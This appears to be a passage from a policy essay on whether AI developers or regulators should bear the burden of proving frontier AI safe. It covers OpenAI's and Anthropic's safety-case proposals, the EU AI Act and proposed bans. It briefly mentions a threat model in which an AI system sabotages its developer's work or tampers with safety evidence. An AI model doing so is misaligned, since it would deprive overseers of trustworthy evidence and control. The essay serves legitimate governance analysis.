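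Sunstein is right about the literal principle, and his criticism applies to anyone who counts L and leaves out D. But it doesn't show that the risks on each side are equal. If building a system too early might kill everyone and building it ten years late would delay some cures, both losses are real, but one is far larger, and only the delay leaves people able to change their minds. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, under which people should focus most on the worst outcome. A developer could still answer that delay could also be catastrophic if it lets a less careful developer build the system first, but the developer should have to support that claim about rivals.

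In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasters can't estimate the chance of extinction from past cases, because none are similar enough. Forecasters also can't calculate it from a theory, the way astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. They have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave about 0.4%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of such estimates, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned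 out to be negligible.

Their criticism of the estimates is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that developers should be allowed to go ahead by default. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is low enough. Precise figures aren't always necessary, as with A's 3% and B's 40%. Someone who would accept a 0.1% chance of extinction should be worried by both of the tournament's figures, but someone who would accept 1% needs to know which is right.

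Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is harder to answer. A government that forces people to stop doing something owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a disputed forecast may not be one. But a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and it owes them a justification too. Requiring the company to disclose its evidence and report accidents would be easy to defend on Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, since both would be useful even if extinction is very unlikely. A ban on training large models would be much harder to defend to someone who shares their doubts.

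### What companies now say they must show

OpenAI has voluntarily accepted part of the burden of proof. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, OpenAI would like these to be full safety cases, but it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities keep emerging in unexpected ways.

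In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing describes how the review would work. A colleague outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. The veto rule is demanding because the team has to persuade every leader, although they all work for the company that wants the model.

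In November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Thresholds give outsiders little protection if only the developer can measure them, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. It also reports that the proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits.

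Anthropic has described a heavier burden of proof but hasn't promised to meet it unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each of several levels of capability. For example, if a system could plausibly sabotage its developer's work, the developer should argue that it won't do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, developers may only need to show that the model isn't capable enough to do this. Once AI systems do much of the safety research themselves, developers should meet a very high standard, because the systems might have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether the arguments are good enough.

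These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its earlier policy committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever other companies did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In the formula's terms, Anthropic thinks D could be large and a pause might not even prevent L. That could be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and if they all do, none has to meet the standard. By contrast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, as Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports.

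According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, lists the change among his criticisms of Anthropic. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It used that freedom in November, when it postponed the main training of its next model to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, so the default for that one model, at least, is not to train.

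### Who would lose if the evidence were inconclusive?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the delay of Anthropic's next model and set out principles for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend the wait (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). This wait would apply regardless of the existing evidence, to give people time to gather more.

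A regulator's power to block a model doesn't by itself put the burden of proof on the developer. Under a draft bill that Anthropic shared with some congressional offices in September, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with support from an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz quotes this explanation from Anthropic's head of federal affairs in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The same official said the draft left out some of what the company wants in law. If the government has to go to court, it presumably loses when the judge is unsure, and the model stays in use. Under a licensing system, the developer would lose instead. Calvin thought the draft set an enormously high bar for the government.

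Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes that people can build AI safely, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The company therefore assumes by default that the problem can be solved, and people like A have to prove that it can't. Mowshowitz rightly complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Amodei's belief that a solution exists would be enough to justify research, and his proposed law would require more than belief before anyone trains or releases a particular model. But Anthropic also relies on that belief when it decides to keep building more capable models, and that decision needs evidence.

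The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks to society at large, unless the developer can show that the model is an exception. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering companies to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so a model can still go on sale when the evidence about it is inconclusive.

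California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to convince a regulator that a model is safe. The law also helps outsiders find evidence against the developers.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, would put a much heavier burden on developers. Its signatories, who include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. B could meet the first condition by persuading most of the relevant scientists, even if A was still unconvinced. The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus has to be or who would decide that it existed.

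Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill without such a provision. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A permanent ban makes sense if A is right that the problem can't be solved, or if people don't want superintelligence even if it is safe. If the only reason for the ban is that nobody has solved the problem yet, it should end when somebody does.
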